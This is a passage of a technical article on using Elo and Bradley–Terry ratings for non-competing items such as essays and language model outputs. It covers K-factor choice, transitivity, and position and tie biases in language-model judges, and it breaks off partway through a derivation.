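# Elo ratings for items that do not compete: assumptions, K-factor, initial rating and the stability of scores

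## What is an Elo rating, and what changes when the rated items never play?

The Elo rating system turns the results of contests between pairs into one number for each contestant. Arpad Elo, a physics professor, developed it for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. After a game, the loser gives up a few points to the winner if the higher-rated player won, and many if the lower-rated player won.

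Researchers now apply the same rule to things that never play, including job skills, essays, research ideas, moral acts and the outputs of language models. A person or model picks one of two, and the pick counts as a win. The following terms apply to both chess and these newer uses. An *item* is anything that receives a rating, whether a player, a skill or a text. The *judge* is the person or model that decides which of two items wins, and a *comparison* is one such decision.

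### The two formulas

Before a comparison between items A and B, the ratings imply a forecast:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings, and $E_A$ is A's *expected score*, the probability that A wins (where ties can happen, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie). B's expected score is $1 - E_A$. After the comparison, A's rating moves in proportion to the error of the forecast:

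$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is the actual score, 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $R_A'$ is the new rating. The *K-factor*, $K$, is the most points that one comparison can move a rating. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, wrote the rule for a whole tournament, with the points a player scored in place of $S$ and the sum of the expected scores in place of $E$. The two versions are the same for a single game.

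If two items both start at 1000 and K = 32, each has an expected score of 0.5 because their ratings are equal. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1016, and the loser drops to 984.

Suppose the item at 1016 is next compared with one at 1200. Because it trails by 184 points, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.46), or about 0.257. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.743 = 23.8 points and rises to about 1039.8, while its opponent falls to 1176.2. If it loses, as expected, it drops only 8.2 points. A tie would raise its rating by 7.8 points, because a tie counts as half a point, which is more than its expected score.

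If the forecast is exactly right and the weaker item wins 25.7% of the time, its average gain per comparison (0.257 × 23.8) and average loss (0.743 × 8.2) are both about 6.1 points. Its rating therefore goes up and down but does not tend to drift. If the item wins more often than that, its rating climbs until the forecast matches its results, which is why Elo called the system, in a sense, self-correcting.

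### What 400 points mean

Rearranging the first formula gives the odds that the higher-rated item wins, which are 10^(d/400), where d is the rating difference. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. A lead of about 191 points means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of winning.

| Rating lead | Odds for the leader | Leader's expected score | Leader gains by winning (K = 32) | Leader drops by losing (K = 32) |
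|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 11.5 | 20.5 |
| 191 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 29.1 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 31.7 |

The number 400 in the Elo formula comes from chess. American players already used rating classes 200 points wide, and Elo kept them, setting 200 points equal to one standard deviation of a player's performance from game to game. Under the normal distribution that Elo first assumed, a 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.17 to 1, close to the square root of 10 (3.16). A formula that multiplies the odds by 10 every 400 points, and so by the square root of 10 every 200, therefore reproduces the old scale almost exactly, a match Elo called fortuitous. For essays or job skills, 400 is an arbitrary but workable unit. If the items start with equal ratings, multiplying both 400 and K by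 the same factor stretches all the gaps between ratings by that factor and leaves every expected score unchanged.

The zero point is just as arbitrary. Both formulas use only differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every item changes no forecast and no update. Elo chose 2000 as the level of a strong club player because players expected it, and wrote that "only differences on the scale" have real significance. Essay ratings of 1400 from two different studies cannot be compared unless the two scales are linked, for example by a set of texts that appears in both.

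If both items use the same K, one item's gain equals the other's loss, because the two actual scores add up to 1 and so do the two expected scores. The total number of points therefore never changes. Fifty items that start at 1000 will always hold 50,000 points between them, and their average will stay at 1000, so a rating is a position relative to the average of the set. The same middling essay will end up with a higher rating if a dozen weak essays are in the pool from the start. Chess federations cannot rely on a constant total, since players join and leave with different numbers of points and K varies between classes of player. Much of Elo's chapter on administration concerns the deflation that can follow.

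### The Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians have a model of their own for paired comparisons, and it uses the same curve. In the *Bradley–Terry model* each item $i$ has one fixed positive strength $\pi_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Writing each strength as a power of ten, $\pi_i = 10^{R_i/400}$, and dividing top and bottom by $\pi_i$ turns the right-hand side into $1/(1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400})$, which is Elo's expected score. The statistical literature generally uses natural logarithms instead, $\lambda_i = \ln \pi_i$, and writes the probability as $1/(1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)})$, the standard logistic curve. One unit of $\lambda$ is about 174 Elo points. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives both the model and the Elo update in these units. The update adds a step times the forecast error to one item's rating and subtracts the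 same amount from the other's. A K of 32 corresponds to a step of about 0.18.

The Bradley–Terry model and Elo's update use the same curve, but the model is a hypothesis about how comparisons arise, while the update is a procedure for calculating ratings. The model assumes that each item has a single, fixed strength and that, given those strengths, each comparison is an independent draw. Elo's update produces ratings from any sequence of results, whether or not those assumptions hold. If they do hold, the update is a way to estimate the strengths one comparison at a time. The alternative is a *batch fit*, which estimates all the strengths at once from all the comparisons.

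*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for using this curve rather than another S-shaped one. The simplest, which it credits to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good, is that odds should multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. If this holds for every three items, the Bradley–Terry formula follows, because multiplying odds is the same as adding differences on a logarithmic scale. In Elo points, A's lead of 191 over B and B's lead of 120 over C add up to 311, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. The same requirement lets ratings predict the odds for pairs that no judge has seen, but it is quite a strong assumption about how judges choose.

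The Bradley–Terry model is useful mainly when the comparisons are uneven. If every item is compared with every other item equally often, the model's strengths rank the items in the same order as their win counts, so counting wins is enough to rank them. When some items have faced stronger opponents than others, win counts are misleading, and the strengths correct for the opposition.

### From crimes to chess

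Scaling things that do not compete is older than chess ratings. Louis Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927) is a study of how seriously people regard various crimes. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, listed 19 offences from vagrancy to homicide, wrote out all 171 pairs, and had 266 students underline the worse offence in each, guessing if they had to. This gave about 45,000 comparisons. The scale assumes that if 90% of judges put A above B and only 55% put B above C, then A and B lie much further apart than B and C. Thurstone converted each percentage into a distance with the normal curve, averaged the distances, and set vagrancy at zero.

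The scale could be checked against the judgements that went into it. The positions of seduction and forgery implied that 83% of the students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Other pairs were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. At the top of the scale, rape ranked above homicide once all the comparisons were counted, although 56% of the students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone suspected that this was only noise in the data.

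Thurstone's companion paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), set out the theory, with examples including handwriting specimens and children's drawings. The same person, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he assumed the fluctuations were normally distributed. If one item is preferred 75% of the time, that percentage can then be used to calculate how far apart the two typical values are, relative to the size of the fluctuations.

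The logistic version came from chess. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem of probability theory"), the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo (1929) wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He introduced the ratio formula, chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. Almost no one noticed the paper. In *Introductory note to 1928*, a preface to it, the statistician Mark Glickman writes that Elo and the researchers of the 1950s may not have known of it, since none of them cited it.

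Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived independently in 1952 at the model that is now named after them. It was soon used outside sport. Agresti (1992) illustrates it with wine-tasters comparing chardonnays and fashion designers judging which of two fabrics feels softer, and Hamilton and colleagues list journals, fonts, universities and school assessment among its applications. Zermelo's fitting procedure is still studied, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) examines how quickly it and its variants converge.

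Elo's contribution was a rule simple enough for a club secretary to use. It needs only the player's old rating, the opponents' ratings and the new results. To suit desk calculators, Elo replaced the curve with a straight line. With K = 32, a player's new rating was the old one, plus 16 points for each win, minus 16 for each loss, plus 4% of the sum of the rating differences (opponent minus player, each capped at 350 points). For the item at 1016 that beat one at 1200, this gives a gain of 16 + 0.04 × 184 = 23.4 points, against 23.8 from the exact formula.

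Elo began with Thurstone's normal curve rather than the logistic one. The two give nearly the same odds for closely rated opponents, but at a lead of 600 points the normal curve gives 58 to 1 and the logistic 31 to 1, so upsets are more common under the logistic. In the second edition of his book (1986), Elo reported that both the American federation and FIDE had switched to the logistic formula in their computer programs. Most recent work on language models also uses the logistic curve. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives the usual reasons, which are that its heavier tails fit real data better and that it is easier to compute.

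### Items that do not play

The arithmetic of Elo ratings is not specific to chess. Elo noted this in 1978, and mentioned two psychologists who had already taken the formulas back into the study of judgement. But according to Glickman, the rule was shaped by the need for easy computation for large numbers of players, and by the fact that those players' abilities were "changing over time". The changing abilities matter more now that a laptop can handle the computation.

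Elo described K as a sort of "player development coefficient". A large K gives recent games more weight, so the rating can follow a teenager who is improving fast or a master in decline. The American federation's K of 32 came from treating the old rating as worth about 25 games, in a pool of weekend players whose strength varied widely. FIDE, with longer events and steadier players, used 10. An essay's quality does not change between comparisons. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Elo Uncovered* about language models, which do not learn from the matches in which people compare them. For such items, the last comparison is no better as evidence than the first, so the chess reason for a large K does not apply. The choice of K is then only a trade-off between how fast the ratings settle and how noisy they remain.

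A bigger change is that a judge decides each result. In chess, the moves determine who wins, and the expected score reflects uncertainty about how well each player will perform that day. An essay stays the same from one comparison to the next, but the verdict can vary, so the probability in the formula describes the judge at least as much as the item. Thurstone defined the seriousness of a crime as seriousness "as judged", conceding that his student judges might be quite wrong by any objective standard. A new judge can change every rating in the set even if the items stay the same.

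An expected score of 0.75 can reflect variation within one judge, who prefers A three times out of four, or disagreement between judges, three-quarters of whom always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. The update produces much the same ratings in both cases, but in the second no judge is in doubt, and the 0.75 measures the make-up of the panel. Thurstone's theory began with one observer judging the same pairs repeatedly, whereas his crime scale pooled 266 people who each judged the pairs once. He called this step a weak point in the argument, but defended it on the grounds that the finished scale reproduced the observed percentages well.

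A game result from April is evidence about the player as of April, but the merits of fixed items, such as essays, don't depend on when a judge compares them. The Elo update still processes the comparisons one at a time, so shuffling them generally changes the final ratings somewhat. Boubdir and colleagues hold that the ratings of language models should not depend on the order at all. A batch fit uses all the comparisons at once, so its ratings are the same in any order.

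Finally, the researcher chooses which pairs to compare and when to stop, whereas a chess player's opponents depend on tournaments, geography and the player's own standing. Thurstone could compare every pair because 19 offences make only 171 pairs, but 1,000 essays make 499,500, so a study of that size has to leave most of them out. The number of comparisons per item also varies widely. In the data that Tang and colleagues assembled, some 185,000 chess players had about 125 games each on average, while the 129 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, had about 23,000 comparisons each. The rating alone does not show this difference, so a rating of 1100 looks the same after five comparisons as after five thousand.

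## What must be true of the items and the judge?

Elo's update turns any list of wins and losses into ratings, even one made by tossing coins. The ratings mean what the formula implies only if the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model hold and the judge errs at random, favouring no item and no position on the page. The model assumes that each item has one fixed strength, that the probability of a win follows a logistic curve in the difference between two items' strengths, and that comparisons are independent. Real judges violate all of these conditions to some degree, and some violations do much more damage than others.

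### One strength per item

Suppose three judges rank essays A, B and C. One puts them in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A, and the last in the order C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and a single rating per essay cannot reproduce these majority preferences.

The less transitive the choices are, the worse a single strength per item describes them. In each row of this table, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time. Only A's chance of beating C changes between rows.

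| Pattern | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Order by total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.86 | A, B, C |
| Strong stochastic transitivity only | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | A, B, C |
| Weak stochastic transitivity only | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| Cyclic | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 | A, C, B |

The Bradley–Terry model allows only one value in the fourth column, because odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 must multiply to 6 to 1. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A's win rate against C to be at least the larger of A's win rate against B and B's win rate against C, which here is 0.75. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that A beat C at least half the time. If C beats A more than half the time, the preferences are cyclic. Every Bradley–Terry table is strongly transitive, and every strongly transitive table is weakly transitive, but neither converse holds.

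If all pairs meet equally often, the ratings rank items by their total wins. Under strong transitivity that order is correct, though the gaps may be wrong. Under weak transitivity the order itself can be wrong. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two voters rank three items A, B, C and three voters rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so C wins every head-to-head contest. But A beats B five to nothing, which gives A seven wins against C's six. A Bradley–Terry fit to these 15 comparisons puts A about 53 points above C.

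In the cyclic row, the ratings lose nearly all the information in the judge's choices. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted ratings of the three items are within about 31 points of each other, so they predict a nearly even split for every pair. But the judge picks the same item in a given pair 67% to 75% of the time.

Language models that act as judges do break strong transitivity, by more than noise can explain. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models four sets of 50 items and had them judge every pair many times. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. For each triple, the researchers measured how far A's chance against C fell short of the larger of the other two chances:

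$$\max\big(\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\;0\big)$$

The researchers then simulated how large the average shortfall would be if each item had one strength plus independent noise. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess remained when the researchers held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

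Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as if it first picks one of several consistent rankings and then answers from that one, much like the panel in Condorcet's paradox. A statistical model that mixes several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one that gives each item a single strength. The number of rankings depended on the task as well as the judge. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas and the cities, while the jokes needed about three. The mixture describes the choices well but does not establish their cause, since a judge that weighs several qualities at once could also choose in circles. Either way, the final list is an average over rankings and may match none of them.

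### The logistic curve

A judge can be strongly transitive and still break the logistic rule. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two essays 60% of the time, however far apart they are in quality. If comparisons are evenly spread, Elo will rank the essays correctly, but it will wrongly predict that the better essay wins about 50% of the time when the two are close in quality and more than 60% of the time when they are far apart.

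Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, which covered chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the board game Renju, the video games StarCraft and Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena. They split each dataset at random into halves and estimated ratings from one half. On the other half they fitted the Bradley–Terry model twice, once as it stands and once with two extra terms, which were the ratings of the two players from the first half. If the model is right, the difference in strengths already contains everything that helps to predict a result, so the extra terms should improve the fit only by luck. The test statistic is

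$$\Lambda = 2\,(L_0 - L_1)$$

where $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the lowest losses (negative log-likelihoods) without and with the extra terms. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\Lambda$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2. Tang and colleagues stretched that distribution by a quarter to be cautious. The statistic came to 37 for tennis and more than 193,000 for Go, and the test rejected the model on all eight datasets.

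Chatbot Arena is the closest of the eight to a set of items that do not compete, and the evidence against the model is weaker there. The test with the original extra terms did not reject the model for Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone. When Tang and colleagues replaced those terms with ones that can represent cycles, the test gave p = 0.001 for Chatbot Arena. That p-value is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if it came from a first attempt. A version that used the running Elo ratings as the extra terms rejected the model for Chatbot Arena much more firmly (p < 10⁻¹⁰). But with almost 1.5 million comparisons, a test can detect departures too small to matter in practice.

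Forecast accuracy gives a better idea of how large the problem is. Tang and colleagues had several methods predict each result before it happened and scored them by average log loss, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693. Elo2k gives each item a list of numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. The pairwise method uses no ratings and forecasts each result from the two items' past results against each other.

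| Dataset | Comparisons per item | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | not run |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

With few comparisons per item, Elo clearly beats the richer methods in StarCraft and tennis, although the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for both. In chess, Elo does very slightly worse than Elo2k, and TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, does better than either. The richer methods win on Hearthstone, which has enough data for them. Chatbot Arena has even more data, but Elo2k does no better than Elo there, because the best Elo2k model in hindsight fits hardly better than the best Bradley–Terry model. Language models rated by human visitors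 therefore do depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but accounting for this does little to improve prediction.

Simulations showed the same dependence on the amount of data. Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons among either 1,000 or 100 items, with preferences that were transitive but violated the Bradley–Terry model. Elo did well when comparisons were scarce, but richer methods could outperform it when there were many. A study that compares 1,000 essays 20 times each is well within the scarce range and would probably gain nothing from a richer model, even if its judge's choices clearly didn't follow a logistic curve.

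### Why a wrong model can still forecast well

Tang and colleagues explain Elo's success by splitting a method's total loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed set of strengths, chosen after seeing all the results. The second, the *regret*, is the extra loss from having to learn along the way. A richer model lowers the first part but usually has more regret, because it has more numbers to learn.

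Elo's regret has a mathematical limit. The log loss of one forecast falls fastest when A's rating moves in proportion to $S_A - E_A$, which is exactly Elo's update. The update is therefore a step of *gradient descent*, the standard method of moving downhill on a loss, taken one comparison at a time. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no false valleys, and a general theorem then limits the average regret over $N$ comparisons of $n$ items:

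$$\frac{\text{Regret}}{N} \le C\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}} = C\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of comparisons per item and $C$ is a constant. The limit holds however the results were produced, even if an adversary chose them to make the method fail.

This guarantee is weak. With the constants that Tang and colleagues use, the right-hand side is $30/\sqrt{m}$, which drops below 0.693, the loss from always guessing 50%, only after about 1,900 comparisons per item. At Chatbot Arena's 23,000 comparisons per item, it is still about 0.2, far larger than any difference in the table. The theorem explains why Elo's forecasts improve with data even when the model's assumptions fail, but the measured losses are better evidence of how good the forecasts are.

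The argument also covers only forecasts for pairs the judge actually compared. If a judge's choices are perfectly circular, the best single-strength model gives every item the same rating, and Elo can match it with almost no regret while learning nothing. Low regret therefore does not show that the order is right or that the gaps between ratings mean anything. The theorem also needs an update step, K, that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Most studies keep K constant, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

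### Fixed strengths and independent comparisons

When Tang and colleagues shuffled their chess games 100 times and recalculated the ratings, the ratings from the true order stood out from the shuffled ones (p = 0.01), a sign that something changed over time. With essays, the judge might change. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, warn that companies can silently update the closed models that many leaderboards use as judges. They also show that on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini-2.5's win rate falls from 79.0% to 49.1%, and its rank from second to eighth, when a different model does the judging. A study that changes its judge halfway through therefore mixes two sets of strengths in one list.

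Independence fails when a study counts the same evidence more than once. If a researcher shows a model the same pair ten times, with settings that make it give its most probable answer each time, the ten verdicts provide no more evidence than one. Yet if both items start level and K = 32, one win opens a gap of 32 points, and ten copies of it open a gap of 221. The same caution applies when a judge sees each pair in both orders, as good practice recommends. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of how well language models come up with research ideas, counts the two verdicts as one outcome because treating them as independent would double the apparent sample.

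### A judge that always gives the same answer

In the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-rated item must sometimes win. If a judge always prefers A to B, A's chance of winning is 1, which the logistic curve reaches only when the rating gap is infinite, so a batch fit has no finite solution. Elo still gives finite ratings, but they depend on how many times the judge was asked.

To see why, let $d$ be A's lead over B. Each win raises A by $K(1-E_A)$ and lowers B by the same amount, so the lead grows by

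$$\Delta d = 2K(1-E_A) = \frac{2K}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

This is always positive, so the lead never stops growing. When $d$ is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and each step is about $2K \cdot 10^{-d/400}$. A lead that is 400 points larger therefore makes each step ten times smaller. Treating the number of meetings $t$ as continuous gives $10^{d/400}\,\mathrm{d}d = 2K\,\mathrm{d}t$, and integrating both sides gives, for large $t$,

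$$d \approx 400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{2K\ln 10}{400}\,t\right)$$

If one item wins every meeting with another, its lead grows by about 400 points each time the number of meetings increases tenfold. With K = 32 and equal initial ratings, the exact update gives a lead of 221 points after 10 meetings, 617 after 100, 1,025 after 1,000 and 1,426 after 10,000. Halving K lowers the later figures by about 120 points but does not slow their growth. In a larger pool, the growth is less regular because the two items meet less often and other opponents also change their ratings, but the gap still never settles.

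The order can still be sound, because a consistent and transitive judge sorts the items. But the gaps between ratings depend on the number of comparisons. If two studies use the same skills and the same judge, the one that runs more comparisons will appear to have found bigger differences between the skills. For this reason, *What Proves You Wrong* set a policy in advance for cases where one item wins essentially every comparison against another: it reports the order and treats the size of the strengths as a diagnostic.

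Some current judges come close to this extreme. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had models decide which of two European political parties was further to the right. GPT-6 Luna gave one answer a probability above 99% in 74% of its judgements, while Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, did so in 16%. How much this matters depends on the items. When researchers rate language models, each comparison can use a new prompt, and even a much better model loses on some prompts. A job skill or a moral act is a single fixed text, so repeated comparisons of the same pair differ only through randomness in the judge.

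Milder stretching also appears on leaderboards. Kargi and Salinas had eight judges rate 55 language models and compared the results with ratings from human votes. The rankings agreed well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. They attribute this to the win, tie or loss label, which treats a score of 9 against 8 the same as 8 against 2. When they replaced the label with a win probability calculated from the judge's two scores, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

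Using the judge's probability as the actual score also stops the gap between two items from growing endlessly. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9, A's lead settles at 382 points. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. A judge that gives 0.99 to the preferred item in nearly every pair would push each of those gaps towards 798 points.

### Position bias

Many judges favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes last. A judge should pick the same answer, or call a tie both times, when the order of the two answers is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight language model judges on pairs of chatbot answers that contain advertising, and none was stable under this swap. On average their verdicts were inconsistent 31.4% of the time, and the best judge's were inconsistent 24.4% of the time.

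If one item always comes first, its rating includes the judge's position bias. Evaluators usually correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Recording a tie when the two verdicts conflict is equivalent, since a win and a loss average to half a point. Averaging treats both items equally, but it does not recover the true gap between their ratings. Suppose A should beat B 75% of the time, a lead of 191 points, and the judge multiplies the odds of whichever text comes first by ten. A then wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which implies a lead of only 70 points.

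In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) found position bias when they compared the counselling skills of language models. They judged every pair of conversations in both orders, and one position still won 56.8% of comparisons against 37.5% for the other. Judging both orders shares this advantage equally between the two models but does not reduce it. They then cut the conversations into stages and alternated them in a single prompt, so that neither model was always first, and the split narrowed to 47.4% against 46.0%. This method suits long texts with clear stages, but it would be hard to use with a one-line job skill.

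Another option is to estimate the bias directly. *DIAL* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes the display order. In its simplest form, the log odds that item $i$ beats item $j$ become $\lambda_i - \lambda_j + \delta$ when $i$ comes first, where $\delta$ is the advantage of going first. In the example above, fitting this model would recover the full 191 points. The fit needs each position to be well represented in the data. A single $\delta$ is an approximation, since the bias varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the pair.

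### What a tie means

In Elo's update, a tie scores 0.5 and pulls the two ratings together, whatever caused it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, distinguish three causes: the two texts are equally good, they are so close that human judges also hesitate, or the judge missed a real difference. Ties of the last kind shrink rating gaps that should exist.

Attempts to remove bias can produce such ties. Zhao and colleagues found that language model judges favoured answers that displayed citations. GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse of two answers 50.5% of the time when that answer had the citations. Strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this rate to zero, but they also made judges call ties on pairs where human annotators had confirmed a moderate difference in quality. When the researchers removed the citation formatting in a separate step before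 judging, the judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of these pairs.

Recording conflicting verdicts as ties produced ties in about 24% to more than 45% of pairs in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how models judge the relevance of search results. In around three-quarters of the tied pairs, the judge had been over 95% confident in both of its opposing verdicts. A rating list built on these ties would show two documents as equal when the judge had given contradictory answers. *What Proves You Wrong* therefore separately lists the pairs whose verdicts depend on order and leaves them out of the Bradley–Terry fit.

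### Circular choices by language models

A simple check on a judge is to count how many triples of items it ranks in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for every pair produces circles in a quarter of all triples, so a judge should produce fewer than that. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports this check for two older OpenAI models. For each of four sets of three language models, the judges compared the three answers to each instruction. GPT-4-Turbo chose in a circle on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, near the coin-toss rate, whether or not the models were close in quality.

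Later judges still sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences about long answers, reports rates of such cycles of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Averaging over many comparisons hides much of this. When Xu and colleagues pooled GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, the circles among the 20 models disappeared, although some win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their meetings, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. Because of small errors like these, ranking every model by its win rate against one fixed opponent gave different rankings for different opponents. On average, only 61% of models kept the same rank when one opponent was replaced by another.

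The remedies have mixed results. Judging each pair in both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4-Turbo's circles by 17% to 44%, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because averaging out its strong position bias left many verdicts close to even. Allowing the judge to declare ties made both position bias and circles worse. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased circles. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also found more circles with step-by-step reasoning, even though the judges became more accurate. So choosing the prompt that produces the fewest circles may give a less accurate judge.

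In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models decide which of two homeless households, or two emergency patients, should come first. Under a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, the share of circular triples should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of items, because circles form mostly among close neighbours. In their data the share stayed flat, which they contrast with the Bradley–Terry prediction. But they added items by taking larger random samples from one pool, and a random sample has, on average, the same share of circles as the whole pool, whatever the judge does. The flat share is therefore no evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

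Their comparison of the three judges is more useful, because it shows that fewer circles do not guarantee a more stable ranking. The Llama model had the fewest circles on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least when they repeated the whole procedure.

A standard statistical test for cycles has a related weakness, because it usually assumes transitivity and looks for evidence against it. With few comparisons it will find none, which is little evidence that the judge is transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a test designed to support transitivity instead. But even a judge that passes could be consistently applying the wrong criterion. A judge that always picks the longer essay has no cycles, no position bias and no ties between essays of different lengths, and its ratings will rank the essays perfectly by length.

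## How does the K-factor trade speed against noise?

A large K corrects a wrong rating within a few comparisons, but it lets chance results push a correct rating away from its proper value. A small K reduces this noise but corrects errors more slowly. For items of similar strength, one short formula gives the speed at which an error fades, and another gives the noise that remains however long the comparisons continue. Both start from the fact that each Elo update is a gradient step that increases the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the latest comparison.

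### The update as a gradient step

The *log-likelihood* of a comparison is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the result that actually occurred:

$$\ell = S_A \ln E_A + (1 - S_A)\ln(1 - E_A)$$

A batch fit looks for the ratings that make the sum of these terms as large as possible. To see how one comparison pulls on A's rating, it helps to use the natural-logarithm scale, $\lambda_A = R_A \ln 10/400$. On that scale the logistic curve has the slope $E_A(1-E_A)$, so

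$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \lambda_A} = \left(\frac{S_A}{E_A} - \frac{1-S_A}{1-E_A}\right)E_A(1-E_A) = S_A - E_A$$

The slope of the log-likelihood is simply the forecast error. A move of $\eta$ times the slope changes $\lambda_A$ by $\eta(S_A - E_A)$, and converting back to rating points gives Elo's rule, with

$$\eta = \frac{K \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{K}{174}$$

This method is called *stochastic gradient ascent*. It is stochastic because each step uses the slope from one comparison instead of from all of them. It is the same as the descent on the log loss in the previous section, since the loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

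The size of the learning rate $\eta$ depends on the units of the ratings. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses Elo's rule to rate research ideas from 0 to 5, gives the learning rate as $Kd/\ln 10$, where $d$ takes the place of 400. This is the same step for ratings left in points. At $K = 32$ and $d = 400$, the learning rate is about 5,560 in points and 0.184 on the natural scale, so readers have to check the scale before comparing learning rates across papers.

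Elo's rule is an exact gradient step on the log-likelihood only with the logistic curve. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that for any other curve $P$, the gradient has an extra factor, $P'/[P(1-P)]$, which changes with the rating gap. Elo's first published update used the normal curve, so it follows the gradient only approximately. Szczecinski does not think this matters much in practice, because the gradient from a single comparison is a rough guide anyway.

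### How fast an error fades

When two ratings are close, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line:

$$E_A \approx \frac12 + \frac{R_A - R_B}{695}, \qquad 695 \approx \frac{1600}{\ln 10}$$

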